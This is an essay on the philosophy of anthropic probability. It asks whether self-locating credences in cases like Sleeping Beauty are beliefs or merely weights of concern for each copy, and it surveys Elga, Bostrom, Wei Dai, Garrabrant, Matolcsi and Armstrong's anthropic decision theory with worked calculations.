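# Is Anthropic Probability Only a Measure of How Much You Care About Each Copy?

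## Not knowing which copy you are

Anthropic probabilities depend on how many observers like you exist, or on which of them you are. They come up in cosmology, where rival theories imply different numbers of observers, and in thought experiments about people who have identical copies or who wake twice and forget the first waking. Most of the literature treats them as degrees of belief, like the probability of rain tomorrow. Some writers instead hold that they only measure how much you care about each copy and don't represent beliefs.

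In the simplest case, you are uncertain only about your own position. Two identical copies of one person, with the same memories, wake up in rooms A and B, which look the same from the inside. Each copy has a complete and accurate description of the world, including both rooms and both copies. Neither knows which room he is in, and no further fact about the world would help him, because the description is the same for both copies. He lacks a self-locating belief, which is a belief about who, where or when one is, as opposed to what the world is like.

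David Lewis made the point in 1979 with an example about two gods, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Locating Beliefs* (2022) describes in detail. Both gods know every truth about the world they share. One lives on the tallest mountain and throws down manna, and the other lives on the coldest mountain and throws down thunderbolts, but neither knows which of the two he is. If they found out, they would know more without having learned anything new about what the world is like. Lewis therefore assigned degrees of belief to centred worlds, which are possible worlds with one person and one time marked, like a map with a "you are here" arrow. The two-room case has one possible world, in which the arrow could be in either room.

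John Perry gave a more everyday example the same year. He once followed a trail of sugar round a supermarket, looking for the shopper with the torn sack, until he realised that he was that shopper. He had believed all along that the shopper with the torn sack was making a mess, but he stopped only when he came to believe that he himself was making it.

### How sure should each copy be?

Philosophers call degrees of belief credences and write them as numbers between 0 and 1. In the two-room case, the obvious self-locating credence for a copy to give each room is 1/2. Carlsmith (2022), in *A Stranger Priority?*, uses ten copies in ten numbered rooms and finds it plausible that each copy should give every room 10%. It would be odd to give the first room 13% and some other room 52%.

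The philosopher Adam Elga, in *Defeating Dr. Evil with self-locating belief*, tried to do better than an appeal to symmetry. Al and a duplicate of Al wake in states that neither can tell apart from the other's. Elga adds a coin with a 10% chance of heads that has no effect on the copying. On waking, Al should give heads 10%. If he learned that he was Al, he should still give it 10%, since the coin had no bearing on who he is. The third premise is the one Elga admits is controversial. Suppose Al learned only that either the coin landed heads and he is Al, or it landed tails and he is the duplicate. Elga holds that his credence in heads should stay at 10% even then. Write *a* for Al's credence that he is Al, and the third premise becomes

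0.1*a* / (0.1*a* + 0.9(1 − *a*)) = 0.1,

which holds only if *a* = 1/2.

To support that premise, Elga imagines that the experimenters wake only Al if the coin lands heads and only the duplicate if it lands tails, keeping the other in a coma. Anyone who wakes in this version has exactly the either-or information in question, and Elga thinks he learns nothing about the coin from waking. Weatherson (2005), in *Should we respond to evil with indifference?*, objected that principles of this sort normally confuse risk with uncertainty (roughly, they treat having no idea of the odds as knowing that the odds are even) and that they lead to incoherent views in some paradoxical cases. But both philosophers are arguing about what Al should believe, and neither of Weatherson's objections amounts to the claim that the question is about what Al cares about.

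### Sleeping Beauty

The problem is harder when the number of copies depends on something you don't know. The standard example is the Sleeping Beauty problem, in which the copies are awakenings of a single person. *Self-locating belief and the Sleeping Beauty problem* (Elga 2000) introduced it to the philosophical literature. Elga credits the name to Robert Stalnaker, who had seen similar cases in unpublished work by Arnold Zuboff. Researchers put Beauty to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her once, on Monday. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday, give her a drug that makes her forget waking, and wake her again on Tuesday. Beauty knows all this in advance, and the awakenings feel exactly alike. When she wakes, what credence should she give to heads?

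The short argument for 1/2 is that she rightly gave heads 1/2 on Sunday and has learned nothing since, because she already knew she would wake at least once however the coin fell. People who accept this answer are called halfers.

Thirders answer 1/3, arguing from frequency. If the experiment is run a thousand times, there will be about 500 awakenings after heads and 1,000 after tails. About a third of all awakenings therefore follow heads, and Beauty cannot tell hers apart from the rest.

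Elga's own argument for 1/3 doesn't rely on repeating the experiment. Beauty might be in any of three situations, which are heads and Monday, tails and Monday, and tails and Tuesday. If she learned that the coin had landed tails, she should divide her credence equally between the two days, so the two tails situations must have the same credence now. The researchers could just as well toss the coin on Monday night, after the first awakening, and this shouldn't affect what Beauty believes when she wakes. If she then learned that it was Monday, her credence in heads should be 1/2, because the coin is fair and hasn't been tossed yet. So heads-and-Monday must have the same credence as tails-and-Monday. All three situations therefore have equal credence, and each gets 1/3.

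A halfer has to give up some plausible claim. Suppose she assigns 1/2 to heads and 1/4 to each of the tails awakenings. On learning that it is Monday, she rules out the Tuesday awakening and rescales, so her credence in heads rises to (1/2)/(3/4), or 2/3, even though the coin is fair and may not have been tossed yet. The thirder's problem is that her credence in heads falls from 1/2 to 1/3 between Sunday and Monday, although she has ruled out no possible world and has not yet had the drug. She could have predicted the fall on Sunday, and it seems strange to foresee a perfectly rational change of mind and not make it at once. Elga accepts this and explains that Beauty's position in time has become relevant to the coin. Her credence in heads is 1/2 given that it is Monday and 0 given that it is Tuesday, and with 2/3 of her credence on Monday, the weighted average is 1/3.

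No consensus followed. Bostrom (2006), in *Sleeping beauty and self-location*, described opinion as split between the two camps and rejected both in favour of a hybrid. Elga's argument matters for the question about caring because, as he points out, it does not depend on bets, unlike an earlier treatment of a similar problem by Robert Aumann and colleagues. Its premises are all about belief, so anyone who reads the 1/3 as something other than a belief has to deal with Elga's argument.

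### Two rules for counting observers

The two answers come from two general rules, which Nick Bostrom named in his 2002 book *Anthropic Bias*. Under the Self-Sampling Assumption (SSA), you reason as if you were randomly drawn from your reference class in the actual world. This class is a set of observers that can include people you already know you are not. Under the Self-Indication Assumption (SIA), you increase your credence in a world in proportion to the number of observers in it who have your evidence.

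Carlsmith turns both rules into arithmetic. Start with the prior, which is the probability a world has before you take your own existence and position into account. Under SIA, multiply it by the number of observers in that world who have your evidence. Under SSA, multiply it by the fraction of the reference class that those observers make up. Then rescale so that the results add up to one. Carlsmith counts observers at a time, so that Beauty on Monday and Beauty on Tuesday are two. If the reference class contains only Beauty's awakenings within the experiment, the numbers come out like this:

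| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Prior | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Awakenings with Beauty's evidence | 1 | 2 |
| SIA: prior × number | 1/2 | 1 |
| **Credence under SIA** | **1/3** | **2/3** |
| Fraction of the reference class | 1/1 | 2/2 |
| SSA: prior × fraction | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| **Credence under SSA** | **1/2** | **1/2** |

The SSA answer depends heavily on that "if". If you add 1,000 other waking moments from Beauty's life to the reference class, the fractions become 1/1,001 and 2/1,002, and her credence in heads falls to about 0.334. So a halfer who relies on SSA needs a narrow class, but another of Carlsmith's cases shows that it can't be too narrow. God tosses a fair coin and creates ten people whichever way it lands. On heads, one of them gets a red jacket and nine get blue; on tails, all ten get red. You find that yours is red. Under SIA, the odds of heads to tails are one to ten, so heads gets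 1/11. Under SSA with all ten people in the class, the fractions are 1/10 and 10/10, and heads gets 1/11 again. But if the class holds only people with your evidence, both fractions equal one and you learn nothing about the coin from seeing your red jacket, which can't be right.

Each rule also has implications that are hard to accept. Suppose God tosses a fair coin and creates one person if it lands heads and a million if it lands tails. If you know only that you are one of the people he created, SIA gives heads a probability of about one in a million, while SSA leaves it at 1/2. Now suppose you are the only person so far, and God is about to toss a fair coin to decide whether to create a million more. If your reference class includes those future people, SSA implies that you should be nearly certain he won't create them. Carlsmith thinks the second result is worse and sides with SIA.

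### Where the weights enter a decision

Credences guide action through expected utility. To find an act's expected utility, you multiply the probability of each possible outcome by its value to you (its utility) and add up the products. The best act is the one with the highest total. Suppose a ticket pays £10 with probability 0.3 and otherwise pays nothing. If an extra pound always matters equally to you, the ticket is worth 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 0 = £3, so it is worth buying at £2 but not at £4.

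Lewis thought that self-locating belief would change very little. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he proposed replacing ordinary worlds with centred ones and letting probabilities and utilities govern action together as before. But with copies, it is no longer obvious whether a given number is part of the probability or the utility. Suppose a benefactor will heat either room A or room B from the earlier example, and lets the copies choose, knowing that they will choose alike. Heating A gives its occupant 6 units of comfort, and heating B gives its occupant 4. A copy who cares only about himself and gives each room a credence of 1/2 values heating A at 1/2 × 6 = 3 and heating B at 1/2 × 4 = 2. A second copy has no opinion about which room he is in, but gives half his concern to the person in A and half to the person in B. He is certain that heating A will give its occupant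 6 units, but he counts that benefit at half weight, so he values heating A at 3 and heating B at 2. The totals are the same, but the 1/2 is now a measure of concern instead of a probability. Sleeping Beauty allows a similar exchange, since a Beauty who adds up what happens at each awakening can bet like a thirder and one who averages it can bet like a halfer.

What a copy should choose depends as well on whether he takes the other copy's choice into account, and here decision theories differ.

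An agent who follows causal decision theory (CDT) weighs only what an act causes. The copy in room A doesn't cause the copy in room B to do anything, so he doesn't count that copy's choice as an effect of his own.

Under evidential decision theory (EDT), an agent weighs everything an act is evidence for or, as Carlsmith puts it, picks the act that would be the best news. The two copies are identical and reason identically, so each one's choice is strong evidence about the other's, and the agent counts the results of both choices.

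Under updateless decision theory (UDT), an agent chooses the policy that is best according to its prior probabilities, without updating on any observations. Beauty would choose the rule for all her awakenings that is best according to her probabilities on Sunday, and she could follow it without deciding, once awake, how likely heads is.

In Elga's paper, Dr. Evil faces a choice in which belief and concern are easy to confuse. He is about to destroy the Earth from his moon base when he receives a message. Its senders have made a duplicate of him, who is reading the same message in a replica of the base, and they will torture the duplicate unless Dr. Evil surrenders. Elga separates the question of what Dr. Evil ought to believe from the question of how his beliefs and values together ought to guide his action. He argues about the first, concluding that Dr. Evil should be only half sure that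 he is the original, and so should surrender out of ordinary self-interest. But a Dr. Evil with no view about which of the two he is might also surrender, if the duplicate's pain mattered to him as much as his own plans. Both descriptions assign a weight to each of the two men, which leaves the question of whether that weight is a belief about which of them he is or a degree of concern for what happens to them.

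## What the caring view claims, and who holds it

A caring weight is how much you value a given benefit when it goes to a particular copy. Scale the weights for all the copies so that they add up to one, as probabilities do, and you have a caring measure. If Dr. Evil splits his concern evenly between the man on the moon and the duplicate, his caring measure is 1/2 and 1/2, the same numbers as the credences Elga recommends. People who see a connection between the two sets of numbers don't all mean the same thing by it, though. They may be making any of four claims, which get bolder down the list:

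1. For any self-locating credence, there are caring weights that lead to the same choices (matching).
2. An agent can decide well without any self-locating credences (doing without).
3. What we call a self-locating credence is a caring weight and nothing more (the caring view).
4. Every probability is a caring weight, including the probability of rain tomorrow (the global caring view).

It's easy to slide from the top of this list to the bottom, but none of the claims implies the next.

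### Why the claims come apart

The heating example has two copies and equal credences, but the same swap works for any number of copies and any credences. Let *p*₁ be your credence that you are the first copy and *u*₁ what an act would be worth to that copy, and so on for the other copies. The act's expected utility is *p*₁*u*₁ + *p*₂*u*₂ + …, and relabeling each *p* as a weight of concern doesn't change the sum.

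This doesn't show that anyone could manage without the credence. A gambler who gives a horse a 30% chance will bet the same way as a woman who has no opinion about the race but puts 30% of her concern on what happens if the horse wins and 70% on what happens if it loses. The gambler still needs his opinion about the horse to pick his bets. Similarly, a selfish copy who is 70% sure that he is in room A gives the person in A a weight of 0.7 because that person is probably him. Without the credence, he would have no reason to favour A.

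To do without self-locating credences, you need a method of choosing that doesn't use them, such as UDT or Stuart Armstrong's anthropic decision theory (ADT). ADT drops anthropic probabilities but keeps ordinary ones for things like coin tosses. Even if such a method worked perfectly, it would not follow that self-locating credences are caring weights. You can follow a satnav home without forming any view about which town you are in, but if you do form one, it is a belief about where you are. Similarly, Beauty could follow a rule she had chosen on Sunday and still think, on waking, that it is probably Monday.

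If the rule is enough to settle what Beauty should do, one option is to deny that she has a credence about the day, so that the question "How likely is it to be Monday?" has no answer. Holders of the caring view say instead that she does have a credence and that it consists in how she distributes her concern. Their claim is like the discovery of what water is, while the denial is like the discovery that there is no phlogiston (the substance that was supposed to escape from burning things). On the caring view, a Beauty who says "one third" may be speaking truly, but then the rules we apply to credences, such as the rule for changing them on new evidence, have to make sense as rules for concern. Someone who denies that she has a credence doesn't have to explain those rules, but does have to explain what Beauty is doing when she seems to report a credence.

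You can also accept the caring view only for the split between copies. In the two-room case, a copy has no fact about the world left to be unsure of. But whether Elga's coin landed heads is a fact about the world. So you could hold that Al's 10% for heads is a belief, while the even split between Al and his duplicate reflects only concern for each of them.

If every possible world is also assumed to be real, anyone who holds the caring view about which room a copy is in would have to hold it about the weather too. A complete description of reality would cover all of these worlds, so someone who wonders whether it will rain would be wondering which world she is in. She would be uncertain about her own position, just as a copy is uncertain about which room he is in.

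### Dai's four readings of probability

Wei Dai, who originated UDT, does assume that all possible worlds are real when he sets out the global caring view, but he argues for the view differently. In *What Are Probabilities, Anyway?* (2009), a post on the forum LessWrong, he treats probabilities as weights on possible world-histories and asks what the weights could mean. He considers four answers and finds a problem with each.

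| Which worlds are real | What a world's weight means | Dai's main worry |
|---|---|---|
| Only one | How strongly you believe that this is the real one | It seems arbitrary which world is real, and you know nothing about the process that selected it |
| All of them | How strongly you believe that you are in it | Before you observe anything, you have no reason to favour any world, but the weights can't all be equal |
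| All, but to different degrees | How real the world is | It seems arbitrary which worlds are more real, and you know nothing about the process that made them so |
| All of them | How much you care about it | It seems arbitrary which worlds you care about more |

(The weights can't all be equal because there are infinitely many worlds. If each had the same positive weight, the total would be infinite.)

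The problem in every row is an arbitrary choice. Your starting probabilities describe what you believe before you have observed anything, so they should reflect total ignorance. Dai can't see how to write down such probabilities without putting some information into them. His example is the universal distribution, which treats the history of the world as the output of a computer fed random input. To use it, you have to pick a kind of computer. That choice affects the probabilities, and you don't yet know anything that could justify it.

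One reply is that we never start from total ignorance, because evolution has built useful information into our genes. Dai answers that we can trust this information only to the extent that evolution worked like learning from evidence. That process would also have needed starting probabilities, and those would have had to reflect total ignorance.

This is why he leans towards the last reading. An arbitrary belief looks like a mistake, but we may be "allowed" to have arbitrary values. If the weights measure concern, nobody has to explain where the information in them came from. He adds that this reading fits well with UDT, which never updates the weights. When commenters objected that it permits wishful thinking, he replied that choosing the starting weights is a job for moral philosophy, like choosing a utility function, and that the right decisions still follow lawfully from your preferences.

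The strength of this argument depends on how bad you think arbitrary beliefs are. Some Bayesians accept any starting credences that are consistent with one another, so the argument would give them no reason to move from the first row of the table to the last. Dai also admits that the problem of choosing the weights may remain, since he has only added it to the other hard problems about values, and it may never be solved.

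In 2014 he said that he hadn't been certain of the fourth reading when he proposed it and still wasn't. By 2023, in *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever*, he doubted whether UDT was even on the right track. His list of unsolved problems there includes whether anthropic reasoning really comes down to preferences, and he says that he has mostly stopped working on decision theory. In the discussion that followed, he said he would find it "pretty unsatisfying" if the way to choose a prior in one of UDT's rivals turned out to be "subjective/arbitrary". He hasn't retracted the fourth reading, but he was less comfortable with arbitrary starting points than he had been in 2009.

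### From whole worlds to copies

Dai assigns weights to whole worlds. The two-room case contains only one world, so these weights can't determine how a copy should divide his concern between A and B. That requires a second set of weights, on the people within the world.

The answer to Sleeping Beauty depends on this second set. Suppose the heads world and the tails world each have a weight of 1/2. If each tails awakening gets the full weight of its world, all three awakenings have a weight of 1/2, which scales down to 1/3 each, so heads gets 1/3, the thirder's answer. If the tails world's weight is split between its two awakenings, they get 1/4 each and heads gets 1/2, the halfer's answer. Both halfers and thirders can therefore accept everything Dai says about worlds.

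Arbitrary weights are also harder to excuse between people in the same world than between possible histories, where caring more about one than another may be a matter of taste. The people in rooms A and B have the same memories and the same capacity to feel cold, and if I gave one of them 70% of my concern just because he was in room A, you would think I was playing favourites. The symmetry between the rooms makes equal weights seem right, much as it made equal credences seem right earlier, so we can't conclude from the obviousness of 1/2 that it is a belief rather than a weight, or the reverse.

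A selfish copy cares about himself, whichever of the two he is, and not about "the person in A" or "the person in B" under that description. Philosophers call values like this indexical, and the first problem on Dai's 2023 list is that they aren't stable on reflection. Before the copying, you would want your two successors to help each other whenever the total benefit was larger. Afterwards, each selfish successor wants the benefit for himself, so neither wants to keep to the plan you would have made. Dai points out that UDT avoids the problem only by assuming that the agent has no indexical values. So UDT shows how someone who cares about people under descriptions like "the person in A" can decide well without self-locating credences, but it doesn't show how a selfish person could.

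### Garrabrant and Christiano

Scott Garrabrant went further than Dai in a 2014 LessWrong post, "Preferences without Existence". He believes in an infinite multiverse of mathematical structures, but denies that any part of it exists more, or is more likely, than any other part. He doesn't think "existence" means very much. Instead, he gives worlds with simple laws more weight in his decisions, because he would rather good lives arose from a few simple rules than from millions of bits of special cases.

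As David Matolcsi (2026) explains in *An attempted synthesis on probabilities and infinities*, the result is basically equivalent to Solomonoff induction, a formal method of prediction that gives higher starting probabilities to hypotheses generated by shorter computer programs. Someone using Solomonoff induction prepares for a simple world because she thinks it more likely, while Garrabrant prepares for one because what he does there matters more to him. He doubts that caring more about a world in this way differs from expecting it. He says it makes no sense to ask why we seem to live in a simple world when there are so many complicated ones, because calling our situation unlikely would require a measure of how much each world exists. He concedes that this part of his view is a little fuzzy, and he published it largely in the hope that someone would show him what was wrong with it.

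One reader objected that it made little sense to care less about people because they run on uglier physics. Dai suggested that you could instead care about everyone equally and count more copies of the people in simple worlds, since a larger share of all possible programs produce those worlds. But the weights then depend on a way of counting programs, which someone also has to choose. Garrabrant agreed with most of this but wouldn't say that there *are* more copies, because he thinks the only measure is the one he himself assigns. Like Dai, he puts weights on worlds, and he doesn't discuss how to divide concern among the people within a world.

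Paul Christiano's position is less clear. *PSA*, a LessWrong post about rival ways of weighting possible realities, lists him with Dai and Garrabrant as a supporter of a "caring measure", and contrasts them with believers in an objective one, such as Max Tegmark and Jürgen Schmidhuber. Matolcsi also thinks that Christiano once defined the probability of being in a simulation by asking which experiences you would trade for which. But people who think this probability is a belief can also use that definition to get a number to act on, so it commits Christiano to matching and perhaps to nothing stronger.

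*PSA* also calls the caring measure "a bit unmotivated", arguing that our probabilities shouldn't depend entirely on our preferences. The post does accept that preferences affect probabilities to some extent. I think the criticism is unfair to Dai, who does give a motive, but it's a reasonable complaint about the global view, since most people's confidence that it will rain doesn't seem to vary with what they want.

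### Matolcsi's allocation of care

Matolcsi, a mathematician by training, worked out his own version in three posts. In the first, *Probabilities are not the right concept*, he tries to define a probability as the odds at which you would be equally happy to bet either way. This works well enough for rain, but he finds that for Sleeping Beauty the probability depends on the prize.

Suppose that each time Beauty wakes, she can choose between two offers. Under the first, she gets a piece of chocolate if the coin landed heads. Under the second, she gets it if a fresh random number between 0 and 1 falls below *p*. Her probability of heads is the *p* at which she has no preference. If two identical chocolates, both forgotten, are exactly twice as good as one, *p* is 1/3. But she might think that repeating the same forgotten experience adds nothing. Then all that matters is whether she gets at least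 one chocolate. The first offer gives her a 1/2 chance of that. The second gives her a chance of *p* if the coin landed heads and 1 − (1 − *p*)² if it landed tails. The two offers are equally good when

½*p* + ½(1 − (1 − *p*)²) = ½,

so *p* is about 0.382. Matolcsi himself thinks that the second chocolate is worth something but less than the first, which would put his probability of heads somewhere in between.

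He finds this an unnatural way for a probability to behave, and so do I. He gets back to 1/3 by making the prize a happy planet that appears somewhere far away, but that fails for other questions. If the question is how likely you are to be in a simulation, for example, it's unclear whether the planet should appear inside the simulation or outside it. So he keeps probabilities for everyday matters such as rain and inflation, and reads them as the odds he would accept with planets as prizes, assuming that we aren't in a simulation and that the world is material. For anthropic questions, he refuses to give a probability and asks what the bet is. He is reluctant to choose between SIA and SSA for the same reason, although he thinks SIA is generally closer to the truth.

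At this point he doesn't hold the caring view, because he denies that the anthropic question has an answer. Someone who holds the view would say that it does, and that the answer is about how much you care about each copy. His everyday probabilities also differ slightly from the ordinary kind, because he defines them by what he would prefer. They work as probabilities because the usual disagreements about value make little difference to bets on the weather.

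Matolcsi still needs weights. If there are infinitely many worlds, then infinitely many versions of you will be glad of an umbrella and infinitely many will carry one for nothing, so you can't decide by counting them. One proposal, which goes back to Dai in the 1990s, though Dai later rejected it, is that the weights are a feature of reality. On this view, worlds with shorter descriptions are more real, and so are moments that are easier to locate within them. People call this degree of reality "reality fluid".

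Matolcsi gives several reasons for not believing in reality fluid. Nobody could observe how much of it there was anywhere. If the far side of your room had hardly any, you wouldn't notice when you walked there. Your only evidence could be that you find yourself at this moment rather than another, and it's hard to learn much from a single data point. People could also manipulate it in strange ways. A civilisation that built the largest golden obelisk in the universe would become more real, because it would be easier to locate than its neighbours. Even if reality fluid did exist, he thinks it would still be up to him how much to care about the places that had more of it, so he might as well start from what he cares about.

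The first two reasons seem to me better than the third, which depends on his view that there is no objective morality. The third also proves too much, since I could decide to care only about what happens if a coin lands heads, and that wouldn't show that the coin had no chance of landing tails. Someone who gives up reality fluid doesn't have to accept caring weights either, because she can choose the first row of Dai's table and say that only one world is real.

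In the last post of the sequence, Matolcsi calls his replacement OSAC, for "Optimization with Subjective Allocation of Care". You start with a collection of distributions, each spreading your concern over worlds and moments within them, and give each a share of your total concern. One of his examples covers every point in space and time, with a discount of 1% for each billion years after the Big Bang. Suppose this distribution gets a 2% share, and an act raises the proportion of it that contains joy from 0.002 to 0.003. The act then adds 0.02 × 0.001 = 0.00002 to the total. You add up these effects across all the distributions, including the effects of other agents whose decisions are logically correlated with yours.

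No distribution can contribute more than its share. A 2% share would stay at 2% even if you discovered that space had a hundred times as many stars as you thought. Matolcsi wants this cap so that a far-fetched theory can't determine all his decisions just because it predicts an infinite reward.

Matolcsi differs from Garrabrant over where the concern should go. Garrabrant gives priority to simplicity, while Matolcsi sees no reason to care that much about simple worlds. He puts the share of his concern that depends on mathematical simplicity at around 0.1%, a figure he admits he made up. He says he cares just as much about the most dramatic worlds, or about making the worst moments a little less bad. He returns to a fairly ordinary outlook through an account of learning. Because he chooses the weights himself, he can also decline to care more about whoever has the biggest obelisk.

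When Matolcsi does translate a question about a theory's probability into this framework, he gives the fraction of his influence over what he values that comes from worlds where the theory is true. This number depends on what he can do as well as on what he cares about, so it isn't quite a caring weight. If I could do nothing to help or harm anyone in a certain kind of world, such worlds would have no share of my influence, however much I cared about the people in them. Someone with ordinary beliefs could still think it very likely that she lived in a world like that, and add that it made no difference to what she should do. When pressed for a probability that Jesus rose from the dead, Matolcsi offers 1 in 20,000 as the least misleading answer, but he insists that it isn't really a probability.

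His main worry about OSAC is that it is subjective. In a hard case, he could "just make up ad hoc weights" until he got the answer he wanted. He would like to see whether two people applying it independently to puzzles he hasn't covered would reach similar conclusions. He expects they would if both thought deeply enough, but he isn't certain.

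## How caring about copies produces betting odds

Matolcsi can choose any weights he likes, but two simple ways of caring about your own awakenings produce the halfer's 1/2 and the thirder's 1/3. Armstrong (2017) gets both numbers from one bet in *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*.

Each time Beauty wakes, she can buy a coupon that pays £1 if the coin landed tails and nothing if it landed heads. Assume that an extra pound always matters equally to her. Her awakenings feel exactly alike, so she will set the same maximum price at each of them, and on Sunday she can work out what she would like that price to be.

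Call the price *x*, in pounds. On heads she wakes once, buys one coupon and loses *x*. On tails she wakes twice, buys two coupons and gains 1 − *x* on each. If she adds up what happens at all her awakenings, the plan to buy is worth

½(−*x*) + ½ × 2(1 − *x*) = 1 − 3*x*/2,

which is positive as long as *x* is below 2/3. So she should pay up to about 67p, like someone who is two-thirds sure of tails.

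She might instead care about how her awakenings do on average. The heads term stays the same, but on tails the average gain is only 1 − *x*, however many coupons she buys. The plan is now worth

½(−*x*) + ½(1 − *x*) = ½ − *x*,

and she should pay no more than 50p, like someone who thinks heads and tails equally likely. At 60p, the Beauty who adds expects to come out 10p ahead and the Beauty who averages expects to end up 10p behind.

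Both calculations use a probability of 1/2 for heads. Beauty decides only whether to count the tails gain twice or once, without asking how likely she is to be at one awakening rather than another. Adding is natural if all the winnings go into one bank account or to a cause she is devoted to. Averaging is a strange way to treat two days of one person's life, but Armstrong finds it more intuitive in a variant with no Sunday, where a machine creates one person or two depending on the coin.

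The method also works for bets about which day it is. Suppose the coupon pays £1 if today is Monday. On heads she gains 1 − *x*. On tails she gains 1 − *x* on Monday and loses *x* on Tuesday, which comes to 1 − 2*x* in total or ½ − *x* on average. The break-even price is 2/3 if she adds the two days' results and 3/4 if she averages them, which are the probabilities of Monday that Armstrong calculates from SIA and SSA respectively.

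### The general formula

If every copy follows the same plan, the value of the plan is the sum, over all the copies in all the worlds, of P(world of *i*) × *c*(*i*) × *u*(*i*). Here P(world of *i*) is the probability of the world that contains copy *i*, *c*(*i*) is the weight you give that copy, and *u*(*i*) is the benefit that copy gets from the plan.

Now divide the whole sum by the total of P(world of *i*) × *c*(*i*). Dividing every plan's value by the same positive number doesn't change which plan is best, but the numbers in front of the benefits now add up to one:

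implied probability of being copy *i* = P(world of *i*) × *c*(*i*) / Σ P(world of *j*) × *c*(*j*),

where Σ means "add up over every copy *j*". What began as a plan for several people, weighted by concern, now has the same form as the expected utility of one selfish person who doesn't know which of them he is.

If each copy has a weight of 1 in every world, a world with *N* copies ends up with *N* times its prior, as SIA requires. If each copy in a world of *N* copies has a weight of 1/*N*, the world keeps its prior and its copies share that prior equally, as SSA requires when the reference class contains only the copies.

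Armstrong can also reproduce SSA's trouble with reference classes. Suppose Beauty averages over herself and 1,000 other people who take no part in the experiment. The average now covers 1,001 people on heads and 1,002 on tails, so the gain on tails is 2(1 − *x*)/1,002 and the loss on heads is *x*/1,001. Her break-even price rises from 1/2 to 2,002/3,004, or about 0.666. SSA gives exactly that credence in tails when the reference class includes 1,000 other waking moments from Beauty's life. It has always been hard to say what makes a reference class the right one. For a Beauty who averages, the corresponding question is whom she cares about, and nobody expects the answer to depend on the coin. This seems to count in favour of reading SSA's numbers as concern, although it's still odd that she should pay more for a coupon on a coin toss because she has started to care about strangers.

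Armstrong treats the Doomsday argument in the same way. According to that argument, if you reason as though you were drawn at random from everyone who will ever live, you should expect humanity to die out fairly soon, because your birth would be surprisingly early if trillions of people were still to come. Suppose that event X would save humanity and raise the number of people who ever live from 100 billion to a trillion, while event Y does not affect survival. The events are independent, each with a probability of 1/2. Someone who cares about the average can choose a coupon that pays £1 if X happens or one that pays £1 if Y happens. A pound adds ten times as much to the average in the smaller population, so call its effect 1 there and 0.1 in the larger population. The X coupon pays only in the larger population, so it is worth ½ × 0.1 = 0.05. The Y coupon can pay in either population, so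 it is worth ½(½ × 0.1 + ½ × 1) = 0.275.

She would therefore pay more than five times as much for the Y coupon, even though she thinks X and Y are equally likely. Someone watching her bets might conclude that she expected doom. Armstrong attributes her choice to a quirk of caring about averages.

The formula puts hardly any limits on the weights. If Beauty cared four and a half times as much about each tails awakening as about the heads one, she would bet as though she were 90% sure of tails. So the derivation shows that concern can produce the familiar odds, but not that anyone ought to have the weights that produce them. It also leaves open whether anyone could tell from her choices which part of the product was belief and which was concern.

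### Prizes that don't add up

The formula also assumes that a benefit to one copy counts for the same amount whatever the other copies get. This is usually true of money but may not be true of chocolate. In Matolcsi's chocolate bet, the probability of heads differed depending on whether a second, forgotten chocolate was worth as much as the first or nothing, and one equation gives the probability for any value in between.

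Let *k* be the value of a second forgotten chocolate, if the first is worth 1. The first offer, a chocolate on heads, is worth ½. The second, a chocolate whenever a fresh random number falls below *p*, is worth *p* on heads. On tails she gets exactly one chocolate with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*) and two with probability *p*², which gives a value of 2*p*(1 − *p*) + (1 + *k*)*p*², or 2*p* − (1 − *k*)*p*². Setting the offers equal and doubling both sides gives

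1 = 3*p* − (1 − *k*)*p*².

| Value of the second chocolate (*k*) | Implied probability of heads |
|---|---|
| 1 (as good as the first) | 0.333 |
| 0.5 | 0.354 |
| 0 (adds nothing) | 0.382 |

The coin and the awakenings are the same in every row, and only Beauty's opinion about repeated pleasures changes.

The Beauty in the bottom row gives a single chocolate on tails its full value and a second one none. A Beauty who averages would give a single chocolate half its value, which is why the bottom row is not 1/2. No fixed weights on Monday and Tuesday can describe the Beauty in the bottom row, because Tuesday's chocolate is worth 1 if she had none on Monday and nothing if she did. The result also depends on drawing a separate random number each day. On tails this gives her two chances of a number below *p*, so a fairly low *p* is enough to make the second offer attractive. If the researchers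 drew one number and used it on both days, the second offer would be worth (1 + *k*)*p* on tails, and the implied probability would be 1/(2 + *k*), which ranges from 1/3 to the halfer's 1/2.

So part of what looks like a credence in heads depends on how the researchers run their random number generator. A defender of the caring view can answer that bad prizes also distort measurements of ordinary probabilities. In *Probabilities are not the right concept*, Matolcsi points out that you can't measure someone's credence in hyperinflation by offering her ten dollars if it happens, because ten dollars would then buy very little. The remedy in both cases is a prize whose value stays the same and adds up. But nearly everyone thinks that the person betting on hyperinflation has a credence that the dollars measure badly, while people disagree about whether Beauty has a credence for the chocolate to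 mismeasure.

### How ADT links the copies

The coupon calculation is done from Beauty's point of view on Sunday, but she has to buy the coupons on Monday and Tuesday. Armstrong applies the calculation to those days using principles about decisions, none of which involves the probability that she is at a given awakening.

He first assumes that an agent can commit herself to a future decision, unless her later self won't remember the commitment or will have different preferences. Beauty can therefore commit on Sunday to what she will decide on Monday and Tuesday, but she can't commit on Monday to what she will decide on Tuesday, because by then she will have forgotten the commitment.

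The variant with no Sunday needs a further principle, because nobody exists beforehand to make a commitment. Armstrong assumes that how a problem came about doesn't matter, so long as the agents, choices, consequences and probabilities are the same. People fresh from the machine should then choose as they would if they were copies of an earlier Beauty who had made a plan. To support this, he imagines that Beauty has forgotten everything before Monday and that someone offers, for a fee, to restore her memories for long enough to make the decision. It seems that she shouldn't pay, since nothing she could remember would change what she ought to do. (He has a third principle for selfish copies. Their case is harder, because what they should pay depends on what each of them counts as herself.)

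The method so far assumes identical copies, but ADT extends it to agents who differ, using what Armstrong calls linkings. A linking is a restriction on the combinations of decisions that two agents could reach, such as "we will both choose the same". It is self-confirming if believing it would lead the agents to make it true. Two identical copies reason alike from whatever they both believe, so a shared belief that they will choose alike comes true, while a shared belief that they will choose differently turns out false. An agent who follows ADT accepts a self-confirming linking with any agent who would also accept it. She then picks the act with the highest expected utility given that linking, using the ordinary probabilities of the worlds.

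In Armstrong's example, two copies devoted to the same cause each have an independent 50% chance of liking the coupon's colour enough to value it at an extra 5p. Below £2/3 both will buy whether or not they like the colour, and above about 72p neither will, so at those prices each can safely assume the other will make the same choice. Between those prices, acting on that assumption could lead a copy who likes the colour to buy and one who doesn't to refuse, which would make the assumption false.

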